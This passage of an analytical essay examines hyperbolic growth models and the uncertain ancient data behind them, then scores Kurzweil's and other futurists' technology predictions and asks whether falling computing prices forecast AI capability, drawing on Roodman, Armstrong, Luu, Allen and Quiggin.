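In his preferred fit, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance that it never does is about 10^−69. These figures are conditional on the model being correct, and other reasonable choices move the date by much more than eight years. Using data going back a million years, he got 2041 with figures for every decade after 1950 and 2060 with figures for every year. When he fitted the same model to population alone, he got 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

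The recent slowdown is a serious problem for the 2047 date. Without shocks or depreciation, output in this model grows at a rate of 1/[B × (T − t)] in year t. With B at 0.55 and T at 2047, that is 6.5% a year in 2019, while actual growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. The forecast is based only on the level of output, not its recent growth rate, so it starts with an immediate jump to growth well above the recent average.

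Roodman found the same weakness when he checked his model. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicted, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the predictions. Independent shocks should not come in such long runs. He leaves open whether the last two centuries of fairly steady growth per person are a pause in the acceleration or the start of something slower.

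The supply of usable energy rules out infinite output, and he doesn't expect it. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests and could collapse as well as take off. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output falls to zero just as it seems about to explode.

### Guesses about antiquity

The choice between a hyperbola and a series of phases depends on whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. This is hard to establish because many researchers rely on the same reconstructions. Kremer and Roodman both took their population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 largely from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*.

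Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones got their population estimates in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, and concluded that most of the estimates for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but give populations back to 400 BC. For 35% of countries, they assign the same population growth between AD 1 and 1000.

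They also chose a world total for AD 1 that was lower than other estimates, partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. In Kremer's table, population growth clearly accelerated, with a doubling time of about 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and about 1,100 years from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the doubling times become about 1,700 and 2,000 years, which means growth slowed. HYDE, a population database used in climate research, gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for that date.

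Output figures are weaker still, because they also require estimates of income. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC and earlier. Between that date and 1500, he filled gaps in economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates by assuming that income rose with population. Maddison's figures show income per person falling slightly between AD 1 and 1000, then rising by a quarter by 1500. DeLong's show a large rise by 1000 and almost none over the next 500 years. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* quotes another economic historian, Gregory Clark, who compared Maddison's pre-1820 figures to fake medieval relics.

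Roodman tested how much such errors matter by raising or lowering the whole series, with the largest changes to the oldest values. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the case where the figure for AD 1 is too low and its neighbours are about right. That kind of error can make growth appear to accelerate.

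The fullest debate over this evidence followed Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a post on an effective altruism forum. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological data, such as radiocarbon dates, and found almost no evidence that the industrial revolution continued a long hyperbolic trend. A one-off jump in growth fitted the evidence at least as well.

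The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but said that discarding them removed only about a third of the relevant evidence. The remaining evidence includes the data since 1500, which are the most reliable and show growth speeding up over centuries. A sequence of three exponentials fits that pattern badly. He also argued that the three exponentials need more adjustable constants, and that people take them seriously mainly because of traditional stories about revolutions, which are no more reliable than the numbers.

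Both arguments have force, but Christiano's doesn't establish a long-run law, because a single drawn-out transition would also produce acceleration since 1500. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, with a hyperbola only from about 1700. The hyperbola's end date is 2030, close to von Foerster's, but in this fit it covers only about three of the 120 centuries. The slow early exponential may be partly an artifact, since reconstructors like McEvedy and Jones assumed steady growth where they had no data.

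In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may well have sped up in bursts, but argued that this doesn't rule out a singularity. If each of Hanson's phases is shorter and faster than the last, the next phase could give way to another within days, and the sequence converges on a date much as a hyperbola does. He also wondered whether, with data this poor, elaborate mathematics gives more insight than an informal argument.

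Other economists doubt that even modern growth is exponential. They study total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that across countries and periods, this productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Further back, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) describes a series of straight lines that became steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If that is right, a falling percentage rate is normal between breaks and the slowdown since about 1970 needs no special explanation, but the lines do not show when the next break will come.

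### Could machines close the loop again?

Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, describes the feedback behind the hyperbola as a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Falling birth rates cut the link from output to people. Worldwide, women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. But if machines can do research, extra output can pay for more researchers without anyone having more children. A commenter on Scott Alexander's essay *1960 The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* made this point, arguing that AI systems can copy themselves, so the human population need no longer be the main limit on growth.

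Kremer's equations show what this would take. Suppose the human population is constant and a fixed share of output pays for machine researchers. Output is proportional to technology, A, so the number of machine researchers is too. Once they far outnumber human ones,

growth rate of A = c × A,

which is a hyperbola again. Now suppose that each advance makes the next one harder, so that the right-hand side has to be divided by A^β. Growth still accelerates if β is less than 1, but not if it is greater. Estimates for the United States from 1930 to 2015, by a method that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues developed, put β between 3 and 4. By that measure, machines that did only research would not restore the hyperbola.

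The result changes if machines can also do the rest of the work. Output then grows with the number of machines as well as with technology, and the extra output pays for more machines. In Roodman's illustrative model, almost all inputs to production can grow this way, with only natural resources fixed, and the critical value of β is 10, well above the estimates. The case for renewed acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much of the economy machines can take over, and less on how fast they produce ideas.

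The population record can't show when that will happen, since the machines played no part in producing it. Christiano suggested a more direct sign. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of the total. A forecaster would have to plot that sector separately to anticipate the change, as with the rockets of the 1950s.

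## How accurate were the forecasts people drew from such curves?

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil went beyond extending trends and described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, including how people would dress, study and drive. Several people have scored his predictions for 2009 and 2019. Their scores range from 7% to 94% correct because they used different lists of predictions and very different scoring rules.

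### What the volunteers found

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports the most careful scoring of the 2009 predictions. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's text into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers online to rate them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so nobody could pick the easy ones.

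The volunteers followed instructions that Armstrong published in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). They counted a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. They gave ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and had to ask whether someone who believed such a statement in 1999 could have profited from it. Obvious predictions received full credit, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

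In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom judged every statement. The table gives the share of judgements in each category, out of 531 for the first panel and 3,078 for the second.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
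| False | 32% | 52% |

Judgements of the forecasts for 2009 split roughly evenly, with 228 favourable and 245 unfavourable. One volunteer made almost a third of them, but weighting volunteers equally changes the percentages by only about one point. A separate panel on a volunteering website was harsher, with 30% of its verdicts "true" or "weakly true" and 57% "false" or "weakly false". Its members chose which statements to judge, so Armstrong and colleagues give it less weight.

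The 2019 predictions, made twice as far ahead, did much worse. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five of them, judging all five false. These were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and a widely available, fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

The volunteers disagreed moderately on other statements. If true counts as 1 and false as 5, the standard deviation of their verdicts on a statement averaged 0.97. It would be 1.4 if the verdicts were spread evenly over the five categories, and 2 if half were at each extreme. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing had become so widespread that it rarely mattered if a student had no computer, which depends on what "rarely" means and which students one has in mind.

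The two highest-rated predictions for 2019 were that an underclass would still exist and that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. The first prediction was fairly easy to make, but the second was perceptive for 1999. Neither depended much on the exact slope of a growth curve.

### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil rated his own forecasts far higher. In January 2010, replying to a blogger who had listed seven apparent failures, he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. By October, he had raised the count to 147 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), rating 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His supporters usually quote the resulting figure of 86% correct or essentially correct.

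Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next few years. This allowance explains little of the gap between his score and the volunteers', because he would still have claimed 78% without it and the volunteers had also allowed him two extra years. Most of the gap comes from how he interpreted his own predictions.

Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing phones carried in pockets, music players worn as pins, and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and the several processors inside a single device. He maintained that three-dimensional chips were in common use, as he had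 predicted, but cited a forecast that one important type would reach 6% of the chip market by 2015.

In *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie argues that such readings make a prediction come true only by making it trivial. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil had said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them. If smartphones count as computers that have disappeared, the prediction had already come true when he made it, since the BlackBerry phone and the Palm-based Treo both came out in 2002. Rennie makes a similar point about Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 forecast of a society that shops and looks things up online. In 1987, the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to do much of this over telephone lines.

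Kurzweil's score for his own predictions was twice the volunteers' score. Predictions that were already true when he made them cannot explain the gap, because the volunteers also gave obvious predictions full marks. But such predictions suggest that even the volunteers' score may overstate his forecasting ability.

The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil's 2009 chapter yielded 108 predictions on his first count, 147 on his second and 172 on Armstrong's. One of Armstrong's volunteers, commenting on the results post of *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), cited a passage predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would remain mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got one out of two even though the only bold part was wrong. Splitting can also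 lower a forecaster's score, because statements that depend on the same false assumption all fail together.

Other commenters defended Kurzweil. Some volunteers may not have known how far the newest products had spread, and most probably judged the predictions less charitably than he did. Kurzweil also complained, reasonably, that critics who list only his failures give a biased picture. That objection doesn't apply to Armstrong's panels, which covered the whole list of predictions.

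### Luu's stricter reading

The engineer Dan Luu (2022) tested the 86% claim on Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, had cited that list to support the claim. The list draws on several books and covers dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu judged 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. The count would be 7 of 62 if it included a few more predictions that one could arguably score.

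Luu graded each prediction as written and counted it correct only if every part was true. Kurzweil had predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because genetic algorithms were not, although neural networks were by then the dominant method in AI. Someone who acted on that prediction in 1999 would have done very well, so the strict rule understates how useful it was. But Luu found that the correct predictions tended to be the dull ones, such as continued economic growth without a global collapse and wide use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999.

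Kurzweil's record was not unusual among the futurists Luu examined. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of a 1997 book, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10% on a 1998 book. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, who wrote two of the best-selling books about the future, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score.

Luu also looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, mostly about the following five to ten years of his own industry. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Luu chose these two because they were known to have done well, so they can't show how common good forecasting is. Luu attributes the difference to method: the better forecasters of technology knew their subject in detail and examined their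 own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, to everything.

Luu also objects to how people cite Armstrong's results. The 12% in the 2019 column is the share of *verdicts* that were "true", not the share of predictions. Averaging the verdicts on each statement instead leaves only 3 of the 105 statements that round to "true". This correction is fair, but averaging moves any statement that people disagree about towards the middle, so it also reduces the share that is plainly false. That share drops from 52% to 30%, because only 32 statements average 4.5 or more.

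Luu also calls the pooled percentages meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. Skipping is a serious problem for 2009, where most of the nine volunteers judged only part of the list. It matters much less for 2019, where the 24 volunteers who judged every statement supplied 82% of the verdicts.

### Quantities, products and habits

None of these scores distinguishes between predictions read directly off a growth curve and predictions that needed further guesses. Kurzweil's lists include predictions about how much computing people would be able to buy or build, which products would work, and what people would choose to do with them.

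Few of the predictions are about hardware quantities, and Luu left most of those out. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009. Luu calls this technically true if one counts peak speed, but did not score it because peak speed is a poor measure of what a computer can do. Luu left out the forecast of brain-equivalent computers for the same reason. The 7% is therefore almost no evidence about the accuracy of the measured curves, since it mainly reflects the predictions Kurzweil based on them.

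The supercomputer forecast is easier to check. Kurzweil expected a top machine to reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations a second, by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest computer, China's Tianhe-1A, ran at about an eighth of that speed. IBM's Sequoia, designed for 20 petaflops, went into operation in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both were describing the same error, since an eightfold shortfall is a three-year delay if speed doubles every year.

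Predictions about working products were less accurate. Some products arrived roughly on time in a primitive form. Kurzweil had said that telephones that translate speech would be in common use by 2009, and an iPhone app that translated between spoken English and Spanish came out that October. Other products did not arrive at all. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material of computing by 2019, but chipmakers still used silicon. To make these forecasts, Kurzweil needed to know which technology would win as well as how fast computing would improve, and in his 2010 essay he lists the winning company, project or technical standard among the things that remain unpredictable.

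Many of the clearest failures were forecasts about people's habits. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would dictate most text to computers and read most books on screens. Students would use computers weighing less than a pound, mainly by voice and stylus, while software did the teaching and human teachers looked after motivation and well-being. He expected most teaching and most business meetings to be remote by 2019, but the volunteers judged that they were not. A year later, during the pandemic, many schools and offices went remote almost overnight, using technology that had been ready but that most people had not wanted to use that way.

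Dixon made a similar mistake, although he had the trend roughly right. He saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead. A cost curve can show that people will be able to afford more of something, but it can't show whether they will want it.

Armstrong and colleagues consider Kurzweil's 2009 score impressive for such specific predictions, and take it as support for his model of continuing exponential growth in computing. But they think his inflated self-assessment shows that he learns little from feedback, so they advise paying more attention to the model than to his judgement. This advice is sensible, although the score is at best an indirect test of the model because it is based on statements about clothes, classrooms and warfare.

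Kurzweil says that his most important predictions may be the ones implicit in his graphs, and checking those is a more direct test. In 2010 he still described the growth of computing per dollar as "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential, but the acceleration did not last. Extrapolating from his 2005 doubling rate overestimates the 2023 figure 23-fold, which is about six years of growth at the pace he now reports. An error of six years over eighteen is substantial, but it is much smaller than the errors in many of the stories, some of which describe things that may never happen.

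The curves gave better forecasts only where Kurzweil had good measurements. In his 2001 essay, he called human life span another exponential trend and wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the trend since 1950 had been roughly straight or slowing. In 1999 Kurzweil had predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year.

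### How other forecasters did

Computing also stands out in the record of an earlier set of well-known predictions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale. The ratings were "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

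About 45% of the forecasts passed, but about 80% of those in computers and communications did, so the pass rate for the other fields combined must have been below 45%. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the best-rated predictions were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

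The successful computing predictions were broad, which must have helped, but nobody can say how much because no one asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. Even so, a forecaster who assumed rapid progress everywhere would have been right mainly about electronics. The economist John Kay made this point two years before the deadline, in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He writes that someone in 1966 who extended the historic pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than occurred, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay gives the automated grocery store as an example of a technology that works but that nobody wants.

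Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser concludes that they probably meant a 90–95% success rate. After the hundred innovations, they listed 25 "less likely" ones, for which they would accept even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 5 to 1 in favor, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that.

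A success rate a little under half seems common. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did hardly better than anyone else. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, which fits the pattern in Kurzweil's lists. Futurists who assess their own forecasts tend to report higher accuracy. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight puts his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and recalls that rereading Albright's results was sobering.

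*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes, including method and time horizon, affected accuracy in a larger sample of past forecasts. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, for reasons that were not clear from the data.

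Expert forecasts still had the highest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. This suggests using experts to decide what is possible and trends to estimate the date. Kurzweil did something like this, but the trend he used for dates measured computing, and many of the products he predicted also depended on materials, road systems, medical trials or changes in taste.

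The sample was about 300 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes an extension for the US Defense Department, in which analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the analysts could check 1,055 against later events. Forecasts based on numerical trends again beat those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods did better than a random guess, which is an easy standard to meet. If the roughly half of assessable forecasts that went unchecked were the vaguer ones, the results may not apply to forecasts like Kurzweil's.

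A third study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), analysed 423 forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, about economics, population and energy as well as technology. Its sources included Kahn and Wiener's book. Trend analysis beat expert opinion here too. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. By this standard, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten, which suggests that errors grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. Hindcasts of technology costs show a similar growth in error at long horizons.

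### Right but early?

Kurzweil's main defence is that his critics say his predictions are wrong by decades or centuries, or will never come true, not that they are a few years out. He argues that if a machine passes his Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, his view of the future will still have been right.

Mullins's rule gives some support to this defence. Under it, a prediction made in 1999 for 2009 would count as successful if it came true by 2012, and one for 2019 if it came true by 2025. The 20-petaflop supercomputer just qualifies. The "virtual artists" that Kurzweil expected in every field of the arts by 2019 arguably qualify too. Luu marked that prediction wrong, but within a few years programs that generate pictures, music and prose were in wide use. Speech recognition and translation have also improved greatly since the volunteers judged the predictions.

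Other predictions, some for dates long past, were still unfulfilled when Luu reviewed them in 2022. Kurzweil had expected robotic leg braces to let paraplegics walk by the early 2000s, but Luu found that they were still not meaningfully deployed. Household robots, which Kurzweil expected to be ubiquitous and reliable by 2019, and nanotube computers are more than a little late. The successes since 2019 have come mostly in software, where his predictions had already looked stronger than in hardware design or biology.

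Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that most of his 2009 predictions had come true by 2019, but their evidence is a discussion in an online forum, not a second panel. If they are right, he might be consistently ten years early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Either would explain a ten-year delay for the 2009 predictions. The 2019 predictions would come true by 2029 in the first case and by 2039 in the second, so a panel in 2029 could begin to show which explanation is right.

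A rising score would be weak evidence in either case. Most of Kurzweil's predictions, such as that a device will exist, stay true once they come true, so almost any list of plausible inventions will look better as the years pass. The direction of his errors is more informative. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters in general are as likely to put an event too late as too early, but Kurzweil's wrong predictions mostly put events too early. A forecaster who noticed such a bias could correct for it, but Kurzweil counted only 3 of his 147 predictions as wrong, so he saw almost nothing to correct.

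The defence also fits poorly with his reason for forecasting. Kurzweil says he began to study technology trends because bad timing, rather than technical problems, causes most inventions to fail. IEEE Spectrum points out that a company could have been in trouble if it had taken his dates literally and launched a product that depended on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation.

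## Does cheaper computing tell us what machines will be able to do?

IEEE Spectrum reports that Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a computer will be able to pass as human by 2029. He based that date on the falling price of computing, which he had measured; the brain's computing speed, which nobody can measure directly; and the time needed to develop the software, which he had to guess.

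### The brain as a number

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by starting with parts whose work engineers had already imitated and scaling up.

| Part imitated | Calculations per second | How he scaled it up | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina | 10^9 | The brain weighs 75,000 times as much | 10^14 |
| Locating a sound | 10^11 | The regions involved hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | 10^14 |
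| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10^8 | The brain has about 10^11 neurons | 10^15 |

These results are fairly close together, and Kurzweil adopted a higher figure, 10^16, to be cautious. He thought copying a particular person's mind might take 10^19, because it might require simulating each neuron in detail. But the three estimates cover only sight, hearing and a region best known for coordinating movement. Scaling them up by weight or by number of neurons assumes that the regions that handle language and planning need about as much computation per gram or per neuron. Nobody had imitated those regions well enough to check.

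Kurzweil's price chart projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2025. He moved the date up to about 2020 because chips designed for repetitive calculations could be a thousand times more cost-effective, and idle computers on the Internet could supply another factor of 100 to 1,000. He expected the software about a decade later, around 2030. He had no price series for understanding the brain, so the decade is a judgement about how fast neuroscience would progress.

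Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity includes no separate allowance for software. He expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, enough to add 10^35 calculations per second of capacity each year. Ten billion human brains, at 10^16 each, total 10^26, a billionth as much. He chose 2045 because he considered a billionfold difference a profound enough change.

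### How far an error moves the date

If the brain needs ten times as much computation as Kurzweil assumed, the hardware arrives later by

delay = doubling time × log₂(10) = 3.3 × doubling time.

Kurzweil wrote that a thousandfold improvement in price-performance would take about eight years, which implies a doubling about every ten months. Later measurements show slower improvement. For graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.46 years. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives 1.7 years for AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that, at the rates of the time, the price of ordinary GPU arithmetic would take about 17 years to fall tenfold.

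| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold error | Gap between 10^14 and 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10 months | 2.7 years | 13 years |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 16 months | 4.4 years | 22 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 1.7 years | 5.6 years | 28 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs | 2.5 years | 8.2 years | 41 years |
| AI Impacts, GPUs | 5 years | 17 years | 85 years |

The choice of brain estimate therefore has little effect on the date only if prices fall about as fast as Kurzweil assumed in 2005. If they fall at the GPU rate, his own range of estimates gives dates that span four decades.

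The measured rates differ so much partly because they count different kinds of arithmetic. AI Impacts' figure of 17 years for a tenfold fall in price applies to single-precision (32-bit) numbers. For half-precision (16-bit) numbers, the same fall would take 10 years, or 5 if the chip multiplies and adds in one step. Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, so chipmakers have gained speed by reducing precision. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", an industry claim of very fast progress, for mixing precisions from 16 bits down to 4. By contrast, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 and argues that doubling times of two to three years are too pessimistic for forecasting.

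### The hardware of 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains an earlier version of the hardware forecast, which can now be checked. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) quotes the book as predicting that, by 2019, a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would match the brain's 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. According to *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, the book's timeline gives the price as $1,000.

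Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 was about $6,100 in 2019. The 2019 critique compares the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second, which is about 1,800 times too slow. That comparison is a little unfair, since gaming hardware was much better value. Five of Nvidia's best gaming cards cost about $6,000 and together performed about 67 trillion single-precision calculations per second, which is about 300 times too slow. In the half-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, they were about 37 times too slow. The cards' shortfalls amount to a delay of five to eight years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, or 13 to 20 years at the GPU rate.

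His forecast for memory was also wrong. He estimated that a person's working knowledge takes up about 10^13 bits, and expected $1,000 to buy that much fast memory by around 2018. In 2018, $1,000 bought roughly a tenth of that.

Kurzweil correctly forecast that a supercomputer would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in late 2011. By his preferred estimate, governments and large companies have therefore had brain-scale hardware for fifteen years, but in 2011 nobody knew how to program it to do what a brain does.

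### Would understanding keep pace?

Kurzweil's critics focused mainly on that missing knowledge. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that human-level software requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or a mind built from scratch, and that none of these was likely by 2045. Copying a brain would still require understanding it, because even a perfect scan does not show how the parts behave.

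They also argued that understanding should not be expected to accelerate as hardware does, because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Breakthroughs come irregularly, and some force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* finds too little evidence in Allen and Greaves's article to settle the matter. A field can progress slowly toward a distant goal and still reach it by a given date. To show that neuroscience would not, they would have needed a measure of how far it had come and how far it had to go. Kurzweil also lacked such a measure.

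Kurzweil replied that Allen had misread him. In the passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He said researchers would instead work out how each type of neuron behaves and how the brain's modules connect, then use the brain's methods to guide the design of intelligent machines. He also argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

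Kurzweil's 2005 book contains a better answer to the complexity brake. An artificial pancreas can regulate insulin without simulating pancreatic cells, because the organ's function is simpler than the workings of its cells. If the same is true of the brain, engineers can ignore most of its detail. But engineers knew what a pancreas does before they built an artificial one, and they had no comparably exact description of thinking.

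The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more general doubt in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). Researchers in his field can often state a problem precisely and know what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. He noted that even the best mathematicians could say little beforehand about how long it would take to solve the great problems that were eventually solved. A smooth curve for hardware does not help predict when such solutions will come. If forced to guess, he thought human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

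In a comment below the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that Moore's law could not predict when AI would arrive, but he rejected Aaronson's long estimate. He argued that if researchers can't tell how far away a discovery is, they can't know that it is far away. Powered flight, he pointed out, looked fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before it was achieved. Yudkowsky's argument has held up better than Aaronson's guess because it weakens confident forecasts that AI is near as well as confident forecasts that it is far away.

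### Would cheap computing change the economy?

The economist John Quiggin accepted the hardware trend but questioned how much it would matter. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) describes two possible outcomes of a thousandfold improvement over twenty years. Computers might do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, and so add less and less to economic growth. Or they might take over more and more of the economy, as they had with photography and music, and those sectors would then improve as fast as computing. Quiggin wrote that technical progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% after the sector became digital.

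Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand for computation, ε. If ε is constant,

spending on computing ∝ price^(1−ε).

When the price of computing falls a thousandfold, spending on it drops to a quarter if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.8, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises fourfold if ε is 1.2. A sector's effect on growth is roughly its share of the economy times its own rate of improvement, so growth stays steady only if ε is very close to 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought ε had been slightly above 1 so far, and suggested it might stay near there because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady gains in accuracy take exponentially more computation.

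In the full review, republished as *Singularity review repost* (2012), Quiggin added that haircuts and restaurant meals take as long to produce as they did a century ago. He reposted it in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) because he thought it already contained the analysis needed for the current debate about AI and growth. In the subtitle, he describes superhuman AI as always twenty years away, like fusion power.

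Spending on AI chips has risen sharply in the 2020s while computation has become cheaper, which suggests an elasticity above 1 for AI, although some of that spending anticipates future demand. But the elasticity is unlikely to be constant, because it depends on what people can use computers for. If software can do a lawyer's or an engineer's work, employers can buy computation instead of paying wages, and demand could keep growing for a long time as computation gets cheaper. Quiggin's argument therefore depends on what machines will be able to do, which we can't infer from the price of computing.

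### What deep learning changed

Deep learning eventually gave researchers a way to turn computing power into capability. They write a training procedure that adjusts the connections in a many-layered neural network, often billions of them, to reduce its errors on examples. Nobody has to work out the steps for translating a sentence or recognising a cat. Developers can often make a system more capable by training a larger network on more data, which takes more computation.

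A central premise in Allen and Greaves is that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software". Developers have undercut that premise by creating much of the software without such an understanding, and they still understand only part of how their own systems work. But today's language models did not come from Kurzweil's route of scanning brains and copying their circuits either, although neural networks borrowed some early ideas from neuroscience.

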